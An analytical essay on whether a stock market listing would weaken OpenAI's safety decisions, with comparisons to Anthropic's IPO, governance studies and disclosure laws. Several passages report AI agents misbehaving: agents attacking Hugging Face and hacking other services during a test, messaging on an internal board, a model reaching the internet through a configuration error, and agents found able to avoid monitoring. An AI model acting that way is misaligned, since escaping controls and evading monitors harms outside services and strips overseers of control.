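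The law professor Mark Roe and the finance professor Steven Kaplan doubt that short-termism does much harm to the economy as a whole. Roe argues that if the stock market were discouraging long-term investment, American companies' research spending would have fallen relative to the size of the economy, but it has risen. Kaplan points out that people have complained about short-termism for decades, long enough for underinvestment to have reduced profits, yet American profits have remained high.

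These arguments are good evidence against a general decline, but weaker evidence about any one company. A few large technology companies could account for much of the growth in research while other firms cut back, and profits can stay high because companies face little competition. A company can also spend heavily on research but very little on making the results safe.

### Safety when profits are tight

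Studies of workplace injuries address safety more directly. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel combined American injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it easily.

The pattern makes sense if some of these companies cut corners to reach the forecast, since one more cut would make little difference to a company far above or below it. Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending that managers could control. The link was weaker where unions were stronger and where injury claims did more to raise the company's insurance premiums.

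In the study, companies that beat their forecasts easily did not have the most injuries, as they should have if strong orders were simply raising both profits and accidents. The study can't show that listing leads to more injuries, because all the companies in it had analysts' forecasts to meet. It also covers only harm to a company's own workers, which managers can see and insurers charge for. Managers may take even less care to avoid harming strangers when nobody can trace the harm back to the company.

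Research on buyouts comes closer to testing the effect of listing. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms took listed American companies private. Relief from quarterly targets could explain this, but so could new managers or better equipment. Private equity firms may also choose companies they think they can improve.

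Product recalls are harder to interpret, because a company that recalls more may have worse products or be more honest about them. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found more recalls at companies that had more debt or were closer to financial trouble, and suggests that such companies spend less on quality. A listing could help here if OpenAI sold stock instead of borrowing, since shareholders can't force a company into bankruptcy over a missed payment.

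### Companies that foundations own

Most research on foundation ownership comes from Denmark, where foundations control large companies such as Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that these foundations keep their companies longer than other owners do. The companies carry less debt, replace managers less often and tend to survive longer.

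These are signs of patience, but each has another possible explanation. Founders usually give foundations companies that are already doing well, and those companies might have survived anyway. A profitable business can more easily keep its debt low. Managers may stay because the foundation takes a long view, or because nobody is pressing the foundation to remove bad managers. Novo Nordisk's foundation quickly replaced most of the company's board in 2025, but only after the share price had collapsed.

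Patience doesn't seem to reduce profits much. Earlier studies had found that foundation-owned companies were on average about as profitable as others, which surprised economists, because a foundation has no owners who gain if the business does well. Hansmann and Thomsen tried to explain this in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) by comparing 113 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another. The companies did better financially when their foundation kept more distance from management, for instance by having a separate board.

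OpenAI has little of that distance, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, so their result doesn't prove that overlapping boards make a company less safe. But a foundation that struggles to judge managers' business decisions from the inside would probably struggle just as much to judge their safety decisions.

Danish foundations often exist partly to keep a particular company alive and independent, so caution serves both the foundation and the company. But the OpenAI Foundation's mission might one day require it to damage OpenAI. The longer survival of foundation-owned companies is weak evidence about whether a foundation would do that.

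### Which findings fit OpenAI

No company in any of these samples combined OpenAI's size, losses and charitable control, so each study resembles it in only some respects.

| Study | What it has in common with OpenAI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Includes technology companies and companies that lose money | Asks about profit targets, while OpenAI is far from making a profit |
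| Asker and colleagues | Follows some companies through an IPO | Mostly small companies; private ones usually run by their owners |
| Bernstein | Innovative companies that had filed for an IPO | Filings from 1985 to 2003, many from the dot-com bubble |
| Acharya and Xu | Industries that depend on outside money | Measures patents, not safety |
| Caskey and Ozel | Harm to people | Injuries to workers at companies with profit forecasts |
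| Thomsen and colleagues | Control by a foundation | Established Danish companies, under Danish law |

The Foundation's control would remove one cause of short-termism. In the standard theory, managers worry about today's share price partly because a low price invites a hostile takeover, and they could lose their jobs in one. Nobody could take over OpenAI Group without the Foundation's consent. But managers may also care about the price because they plan to sell their own shares. Asker and colleagues cite evidence that companies cut investment, including research, when their managers were about to receive stock they could sell. OpenAI pays its staff heavily in stock, and the Foundation's votes don't change that incentive.

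Acharya and Xu's finding is the most relevant to OpenAI, because dependence on outside money is the feature most likely to determine how a listing would affect its research. The finding casts doubt on the usual worry that a listing would leave OpenAI's long-term projects short of money. The benefit of listing could still be smaller for OpenAI than for the firms in their sample, because OpenAI has raised far more money privately than most companies can.

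However, a company that spends its IPO money on a more powerful model would count as a success in a study of innovation even if it skipped some of the safety tests. The injury studies are a better guide to how a listing affects safety, though they cover very different businesses. Together, the two kinds of study suggest that a listing would help OpenAI pay for long-term research but would also give managers a reason to skimp on safety when they are just short of a target.

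## How a listing could affect decisions to delay or halt a model

The usual worry about safety at a listed OpenAI goes beyond profit targets and concerns the share price. The argument has four premises:

1. A listing ties insiders' wealth, and the company's access to money, to a price that changes every day.
2. Delaying or halting a model lowers that price.
3. Directors and staff respond by delaying less.
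4. The Foundation's powers do not stop them.

The conclusion follows only if all four are true. If delays don't lower the price, for example, it hardly matters how closely anyone watches it.

### How the share price reaches insiders

A listing could affect these decisions most directly through employees' stock. Someone with $2 million in OpenAI shares would lose $200,000 on paper if a halt cut the price by 10%. Staff already have this financial interest, but while OpenAI is private, there is no daily share price from which to see how much a decision cost them.

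A listing also creates dates when staff care about the share price more than usual. At Anthropic, as many as 315 million existing shares became free to trade on the first day, and up to 303 million more will follow on 15 December, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. The December batch was worth about $32 billion at the 30 November closing price. An employee who plans to sell that week has good reason to hope that no bad news comes first, but will have less to lose from a later halt once the shares are sold.

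Executives' pay can work the same way. Private companies can also pay executives in stock, but a listed company can tie awards to a public share price. Altman received no equity in the 2025 recapitalization, and OpenAI would have to disclose in its public S-1 whether that has changed. Anthropic's founders have far more at stake. A 10% fall from the offering price would cost each of them nearly $2 billion on paper, or about $400 million excluding the 80% they have pledged to give away. Boards can weaken this effect by requiring executives to keep their shares for years or by paying bonuses for safety work.

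OpenAI already gives private investors revenue forecasts that it could miss. After a listing, analysts would publish their own forecasts every quarter, even if OpenAI gave no guidance. The Wall Street Journal expected Anthropic's early investor meetings to cover how safety limits might affect its growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. Existing investors argued that slower releases would not hurt near-term earnings because demand for current models was strong. That argument is reassuring about a short delay, but less so about a halt long enough for rivals to release much better models.

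A lower share price also makes it more expensive to raise money, though the direct cost is small. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and wants to raise $50 billion. The new investors would get about 3.8% of the company, or 4.3% if a halt had first cut its value by 10%. The difference would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than 0.1 percentage points. The greater danger is that investors stop buying altogether. OpenAI faced a mild version of this as a private company when investors hesitated over its autumn round. Lenders might react too, since a lower market value would make it harder for OpenAI to repay its debts by selling shares.

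OpenAI can already buy other companies with stock, as it did in 2025 when it paid about $6.5 billion for io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive. Listed shares would be more useful to sellers, who could turn them into cash. But if OpenAI promised a fixed dollar amount of stock and its share price fell before the deal closed, it would have to issue more shares. Because announcing a halt to a model could lower the price, executives would have a reason to put off the announcement until the deal closed.

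The last way a listing could affect these decisions is through the Foundation's wealth, which is already tied to OpenAI's value. A 10% fall in that value would cost the Foundation billions of dollars on paper but barely affect its grants. To raise $1 billion, it would have to sell 0.40% of its holding instead of 0.36%. Its directors would therefore have little charitable reason to resist a halt because of a fall that size.

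All of these pressures already exist in some form at OpenAI. A listing would mainly make them more frequent and more visible, and would probably affect employees most.

### Whether a delay lowers the price

If a delay only postpones profits, it should cost shareholders little. For investors who want a 12% annual return, receiving every future dollar six weeks late reduces a company's value by about 1.3%, or $16 billion for OpenAI at its autumn valuation. This overstates the cost of delaying one model, since OpenAI would keep earning money from its existing ones.

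Losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait could cost much more. Amodei has written that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

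A halt can also lower the share price by revealing that a product is worse than investors thought, as happened when Merck withdrew Vioxx. But investors may welcome a delay if they think it prevents an accident, a ban or many lawsuits.

The effect of a listing probably depends on how far along the model is. Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for cuts revenue immediately. Shelving an announced model disappoints people who had counted on it, while a delay in early training may go unnoticed. A listed developer might therefore be willing to delay early training but much less willing to withdraw a product.

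### The private-company test of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI had no public shareholders, and its nonprofit board had full legal control of the business. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. At the time, Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year.

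The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The share sale later went ahead.

Staff had motives besides money. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast in 2024 that some employees were about to make a lot from the sale, but others loved their team or feared for their jobs. Many also believed OpenAI would collapse without Altman. Microsoft's offer gave their threat to leave much of its force, because they could go together and keep working on the same technology.

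The board's dispute with Altman was not about halting a model, either. Emmett Shear, who briefly served as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The crisis is still the best evidence that OpenAI's staff can defeat a board with complete legal power when their money and jobs seem to be at risk. But OpenAI was a private company at the time, so the crisis is weak evidence against a listing.

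A listing might have made the board's position worse. The shares would probably have fallen sharply on the Monday after Altman's firing, and public investors would have joined employees in demanding his return. But employees of a listed company could have been selling shares for years, whereas many at OpenAI were waiting for a single large sale that one buyer could cancel. That gave them a strong reason to settle the dispute quickly. In this respect, tender offers may put more pressure on a board than a stock market listing does.

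### What the Foundation's powers can't prevent

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now stop a release without dismissing anyone, so a safety dispute doesn't have to become a fight over whether to keep the chief executive. The committee has already asked for delays. Its power to stop releases and the Foundation's right to replace directors are the best reasons to think something would hold back market pressure after a listing.

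However, the committee depends on what staff tell it. The share price could affect smaller decisions long before a model reaches the committee, such as whether a researcher reports an ambiguous result or how many weeks a manager allows for testing. The Foundation also can't make engineers stay if they object to a halt. It could overcome an open refusal to halt a model if the directors who sit on both boards are willing to use their powers, but it has less protection against staff gradually raising fewer concerns.

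### The case that a listing makes halting easier

A private company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and a few large investors can ask for promises in return. One large public share sale could free OpenAI from that for a while. Public shareholders who disliked a decision to halt a model could sell their shares, but they couldn't take back the money OpenAI had already raised or remove its board.

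How much freedom OpenAI gained would depend on how much it raised. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. At that rate:

- $20 billion would last six months;
- $55 billion, if the listing also released Amazon's conditional $35 billion, would last about 16 months;
- $96 billion, roughly what OpenAI would get for 7% of the company, would last about 29 months.

A long halt would reduce revenue and so shorten all of these periods. With $20 billion, OpenAI would soon need investors again, but with $96 billion it could probably hold back an important model for several quarters. The pressure to list to get Amazon's money would also disappear.

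Amodei made a similar argument when Anthropic listed, saying that its stronger finances would strengthen its resolve to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the IPO, less than a tenth of the $895.4 billion in contractual obligations it had disclosed earlier that month. Money already promised to data centres doesn't help a company much during a halt.

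Anthropic could also afford a short delay before it listed. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, despite an accounting loss, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). The argument fits OpenAI better because its operations still consume cash.

### OpenAI's pauses as a private company

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

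| What OpenAI stopped | Dates in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July attack | It reviewed each kind of work before restarting it |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
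| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | It restarted the run but held back some smaller experiments |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | It resumed both after testing its defences |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of the August restart. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the second pause.

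OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar amount. Some of the cost continues after the pauses. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Astra still came out in early September, so the August pause set OpenAI back by weeks but did not stop the product from being released.

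The September pause is better evidence of how money affects decisions to delay or halt a model. OpenAI was asking private investors for $30 billion that month and stopped training anyway. It cut its valuation target in October, but according to accounts of the round, it did so because investors objected to the price, not because of the pause. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while the round was under way.

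Both training pauses followed failures that OpenAI could hardly ignore. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The two pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop after a serious incident, even when it needs money, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a worrying test result unknown outside the company.

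Outsiders also rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the pauses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found ways for agents to avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the two groups had not verified this.

### Anthropic's promise and what followed

On 19 November, the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote.

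Eleven days later, Amodei announced in an essay, "We therefore delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the learned settings needed to copy it. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

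Anthropic took other steps that would be harder to fake than a new release date. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It also said it would wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45, which added about $190 billion to the value of its existing shares. The argument about market pressure predicts a fall, but the delay may have had nothing to do with the rise. The stock joined MSCI's global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy it. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. The shares had already risen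 roughly 11% on the previous trading day, before the delay was announced, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

Investors had probably known about the delay for a month, too. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, published on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. The company also warned in the filing that pauses could reduce revenue and help competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that this was the same delay. If so, Anthropic made the decision while it was still private, and its IPO price already reflected most of the news.

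Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training. That is possible, but a false account in a prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits, and the staff transfers suggest a real change in priorities.

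Anthropic was less cautious about releases. In September, days after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, it was considering a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its listing. It may have planned these releases long in advance, but the pattern fits the idea that a company preparing to list is more willing to delay training than to delay a product it can sell.

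Competition can explain much of this even without a stock listing. In February 2026, nine months before its IPO, Anthropic weakened a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Yet Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches, said that Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, while it was still private, and probably lost much of its lead.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and says Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

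Comparing the two companies' records doesn't isolate the effect of a listing. OpenAI was responding to incidents, while Anthropic says it acted as a precaution, and they stopped different stages of training. Anthropic's decision in January will be a somewhat better test. The company will have to choose whether to start on time or extend the delay while its shares trade daily and more employees are free to sell theirs.

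## Whether a listing would make AI developers more accountable

Anthropic must tell its shareholders if a longer delay in January would materially hurt its results. Securities law gives the rest of the public no right to an explanation if Anthropic starts training on time and the new model later does harm. Whether a listing would make AI developers more accountable therefore depends on whether accountability to shareholders or to the wider public is meant.

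Under a widely used definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in 2007, an organization is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that posts its safety tests online is open, but it is accountable for them only if someone can penalize it for a bad or false result.

| Who | What they can learn while OpenAI is private | What they can do | What they could learn after a listing | What they could do |
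|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Accounts and forecasts, in confidence | Negotiate terms or refuse to invest | Audited accounts, risks and important contracts | Sell on any trading day, sue more easily as a class, perhaps propose advisory votes |
| Employees | Whatever their work shows them | Report dangers under state law, or fraud to the SEC | The same, plus public filings | Also report fraud internally with federal job protection |
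| Attorneys general | Notice of major changes, and the Safety and Security Committee's contract | Take the Foundation to court | The same, plus public filings | The same |
| Safety regulators | Incident reports and risk assessments | Seek fines; in Europe, restrict a model | The same, plus public filings | The same |
| General public | What OpenAI publishes and reporters find | Stop using the products, or press politicians to act | Public filings | The same, or buy shares |

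Investors would gain the most from a listing, and employees would gain some legal protection. Everyone else would get more information about OpenAI but no new power to act on it.

### What outsiders can check today

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 of its commitments to the attorneys general. It marked only five as "compliant", including keeping the headquarters in California and leaving the OpenAI Charter on the company's website. It called another eight "presumed compliant", largely because nothing public suggested a breach. It considered three potentially broken, and described the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

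OpenAI has since met one of those four by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical assessment, said the appointment satisfied the minimum requirement but not its intent.

Both assessments come from critics, but the evidence does have gaps. As of September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that its audit, pay and nominating committees existed. Court testimony revealed that the Safety and Security Committee has delayed models, but outsiders don't know which ones or why.

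The attack on Hugging Face shows how much can stay hidden even after an incident becomes public. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about these warning signs.

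Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that OpenAI should cover in the annual mission report it promised the attorneys general. An S-1 would probably cover which directors are independent and whether the Class N powers survive the IPO. If OpenAI filed the committee's contract as an exhibit, readers might also learn what counts as a safety decision. But OpenAI would not have to say how often the committee had intervened, what staff had told it about incidents, or how the company would keep its promise to help a rival close to building AGI.

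### Accounts, whistleblowers and short sellers

The public now learns about OpenAI's finances largely from leaks. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reported the company's 2025 results in June. In November OpenAI told investors that its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock pay, had improved to −109%, according to documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. After a listing, OpenAI would have to publish the margin with stock pay included, which is worse, and investors could sue if the figure was wrong. The accounts wouldn't cover safety directly, but they would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI could afford a long halt.

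A listing would also give employees more protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company may not punish an employee who reports suspected fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules, even if the employee tells only a supervisor. An employee dismissed for such a report can seek reinstatement and back pay.

Whistleblowers can receive financial awards from the SEC whether or not the company they report is listed, because private companies can also defraud investors. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects in a case with penalties of more than $1 million. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, then still private, over agreements that they said made staff give up their right to such awards.

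Both laws are much less useful to someone worried about danger. Suppose a researcher finds that nobody is monitoring a powerful model during tests. The researcher can report a possible fraud if OpenAI has told investors that it monitors every test. But if OpenAI has told them nothing about monitoring, there may be no securities violation to report, however dangerous the test is.

Outside analysts could question OpenAI's executives every quarter. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, would have an even stronger reason to look for concealed problems. In 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research revealed that Nikola, a listed maker of electric trucks, had filmed a truck rolling downhill as though it were driving under its own power. Nikola later agreed to pay $125 million to settle SEC charges.

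A short seller might similarly expose an AI developer that had faked its safety tests. But short sellers earn money only when the share price falls, so they would have little reason to spend months investigating a danger to the public that was unlikely to cost the company anything.

### Shareholder proposals

Since 1942 the SEC has required listed companies to put certain shareholder proposals on their annual meeting ballots. Under the current rule, Rule 14a-8, a shareholder needs between $2,000 and $25,000 of stock to submit a proposal, depending on how long they have held it. At an AI developer, the proposal might ask for a report on how the company tests its models. A company can exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026).

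This right may disappear before OpenAI's public shareholders can use it. On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. Comments closed on 20 November. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers adoption likely, since Republicans appointed all the current commissioners, but expects strong opposition and possibly lawsuits. Rule 14a-8 remains in force until the SEC adopts a final rule.

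SEC staff used to tell companies whether they would object to the exclusion of a shareholder proposal. They stopped most of this work in November 2025 and the rest on 17 August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

Some shareholders then went to court. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. But the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that only six lawsuits all season showed that companies and shareholders could manage without the agency's staff, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Lawsuits did rise sharply from almost none, but they affected very few companies.

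Delaware may replace the federal rule on shareholder proposals with a narrower one. On 9 November a council of the state's bar association published a draft law that would take effect only if the SEC abolished its own rule. The draft would let shareholders put up to three advisory proposals a year to a vote at companies worth at least $100 billion. A shareholder would need $250,000 of stock, or up to ten shareholders could pool $1 million of stock, according to Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Proposals, The Delaware Way* (2026).

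Newly listed companies would have a five-year grace period unless their certificates set an earlier date. If OpenAI listed in 2027, its public shareholders might therefore have no right to make a proposal until 2032. Without a new law, their position would be unclear because Delaware's courts have never decided whether shareholders have a right to present advisory proposals, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Considers a Path for Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

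OpenAI's public shareholders could have a better chance of winning a vote than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's founders hold about 61% of the general votes. If each OpenAI Group share carried one vote and the Foundation held 20% of the votes after the IPO, the other shareholders could pass a proposal the Foundation opposed with about 63% of their own votes.

The board could ignore the result of a shareholder vote on a proposal. At most companies, directors who do so risk losing support at the next election, but the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors. A large vote for a safety report could still embarrass the directors into publishing one. But shareholders could also use proposals to complain about costly safety halts, so giving them more power would not necessarily make the company more cautious.

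### Whom securities law protects

Suppose criminals use an OpenAI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and OpenAI's shares fall. If OpenAI had concealed a known weakness in the model, its shareholders might recover some of their losses under securities law, but the hospital could not, because it had not bought shares. If OpenAI had described the weakness accurately in its filings, the shareholders would have no claim for fraud either. The hospital might be able to sue under other laws, but those already apply to OpenAI as a private company.

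A listing might even make it harder to pass those other laws, because many more people would lose money if regulation slowed OpenAI's growth. Suppose funds serving 70 million households owned a quarter of the company. A strict safety law that cut OpenAI's value by 10%, from $1.25 trillion, would cost those funds about $31 billion, or roughly $450 per household. Few savers would notice a loss that small, but OpenAI's lobbyists could tell politicians that the law would hurt people's pensions.

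This worry is plausible but hard to test. Index funds already give savers a financial interest in AI through Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, and the industry would lobby without savers' help. A direct government stake in OpenAI might do more harm, because the government regulates the company and would then have a reason to want a higher share price.

Accountability to investors could also weaken around the time OpenAI lists. The SEC was expected to propose simpler disclosure for the largest companies this autumn, in addition to its plans for shareholder proposals and half-yearly reports, according to the CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026).

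### Whether diversified investors want more caution

Savers who own a little of every company have a reason to care when one company harms the others. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company. OpenAI earns an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, but criminals use the model to cause $30 billion of damage to other listed companies. The fund gains $100 million from its OpenAI shares and loses $300 million on the rest, so it would have been better off if OpenAI had waited.

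James McRitchie, an investor who has submitted many shareholder proposals, sued Meta's directors to try to establish a legal duty based on this reasoning. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). McRitchie argued that because most of Meta's shareholders were diversified, its directors had to consider how their decisions affected the whole economy.

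McRitchie took his examples largely from leaked internal documents. Meta's researchers had linked Instagram to worse body image among some teenage girls, and managers had allegedly kept features that spread harmful posts because they increased use of the site. He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had a conflict of interest because he held about $67.6 billion of Meta stock and so gained from profits that came at other companies' expense.

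Meta replied that Delaware law required its directors to manage it for the benefit of its shareholders as investors in Meta. The Court of Chancery agreed and dismissed the case in April 2024. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) wrote that directors may consider the wider economy when that helps the company's long-term value, but owe no duty to protect shareholders' other investments.

Laster also doubted that such a duty would work well. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock's point that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for society. A fund that owns several competitors might gain if they all cut output and raised prices, at their customers' expense. Laster accepted that harm to outsiders is a serious problem but called state corporate law "a poor vehicle" for solving it. If Delaware imposed strict duties, companies could incorporate elsewhere.

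The same objection applies to AI. A fund that owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet might want them to stop racing each other, which could leave more time for safety tests. It might also want them to charge more. And some harms would not reduce the value of its portfolio. If AI replaced many workers, for example, the fund could gain from higher profits.

The ruling should matter less to OpenAI than to Meta because OpenAI Group, as a PBC, must already weigh the interests of people it affects. Laster noted that even an ordinary company could write a duty to diversified investors into its certificate. The ruling also doesn't stop a pension fund from voting for caution to protect its other investments. But the fund could not elect a director at OpenAI, and it might soon lose the right to put a proposal to a vote. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) was still urging Congress in December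 to stop the SEC from abolishing that right.

### Safety disclosure laws

Governments can instead require safety information from every large developer, whether or not it has public shareholders. California, New York and the European Union have done so, and Illinois's SB 315 takes the same approach.

| Rules | Main requirements | Who receives the information | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | The public; the state's emergency office for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
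| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new state office for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
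| S-1 and later SEC filings | Disclose accounts, ownership, contracts and risks to investors | Everyone | Damages to investors and SEC penalties |

These laws cover harm to the public even when it would cost the developer nothing, while an S-1 can leave such harm out. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, whether or not anyone has misled investors. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

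An S-1 discloses how much money a developer is losing, who can replace its directors and the terms of its major contracts, which the safety laws mostly leave out. An outside firm must audit the accounts, and investors can sue over false statements without waiting for a regulator. California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit of a developer's safety claims, and only the state's attorney general can seek fines under it. Much of what developers must report about incidents and internal risks also stays confidential.

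The attack on Hugging Face might not have met SB 53's definition of a critical incident. Two of the four categories require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophe, which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents escaped during a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the fourth category applies. A listed OpenAI might have had to report the escape to investors within days, even if California did not require a report.

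Another weakness of SB 53 is that it holds a developer to a safety framework the developer writes itself. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities until it has adequate safeguards, and it covers models used only inside the company. The new one lacks the commitment to stop and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI reduces its risk of a fine by promising less in the document that California can enforce.

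The fines are small for OpenAI, which takes in $1 million of revenue about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate. The EU's maximum fine would be more serious, at about $1 billion if OpenAI reaches its forecast of $35 billion in revenue this year.

Delaware law makes small fines matter more, because directors are not allowed to treat them as a cost of doing business. Laster repeated in the Meta case that directors are disloyal if they knowingly make a company break the law for profit. If OpenAI Group's directors deliberately hid an incident from California to protect a product launch, the state might fine the company only $1 million. But shareholders could sue the directors on the company's behalf for all the harm the decision caused the company. The 2% ownership threshold for balancing suits would not apply, so OpenAI's private investors could already bring such a claim. A listing would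 add many thousands of potential plaintiffs, though any damages would go to OpenAI and not to the people the incident harmed.
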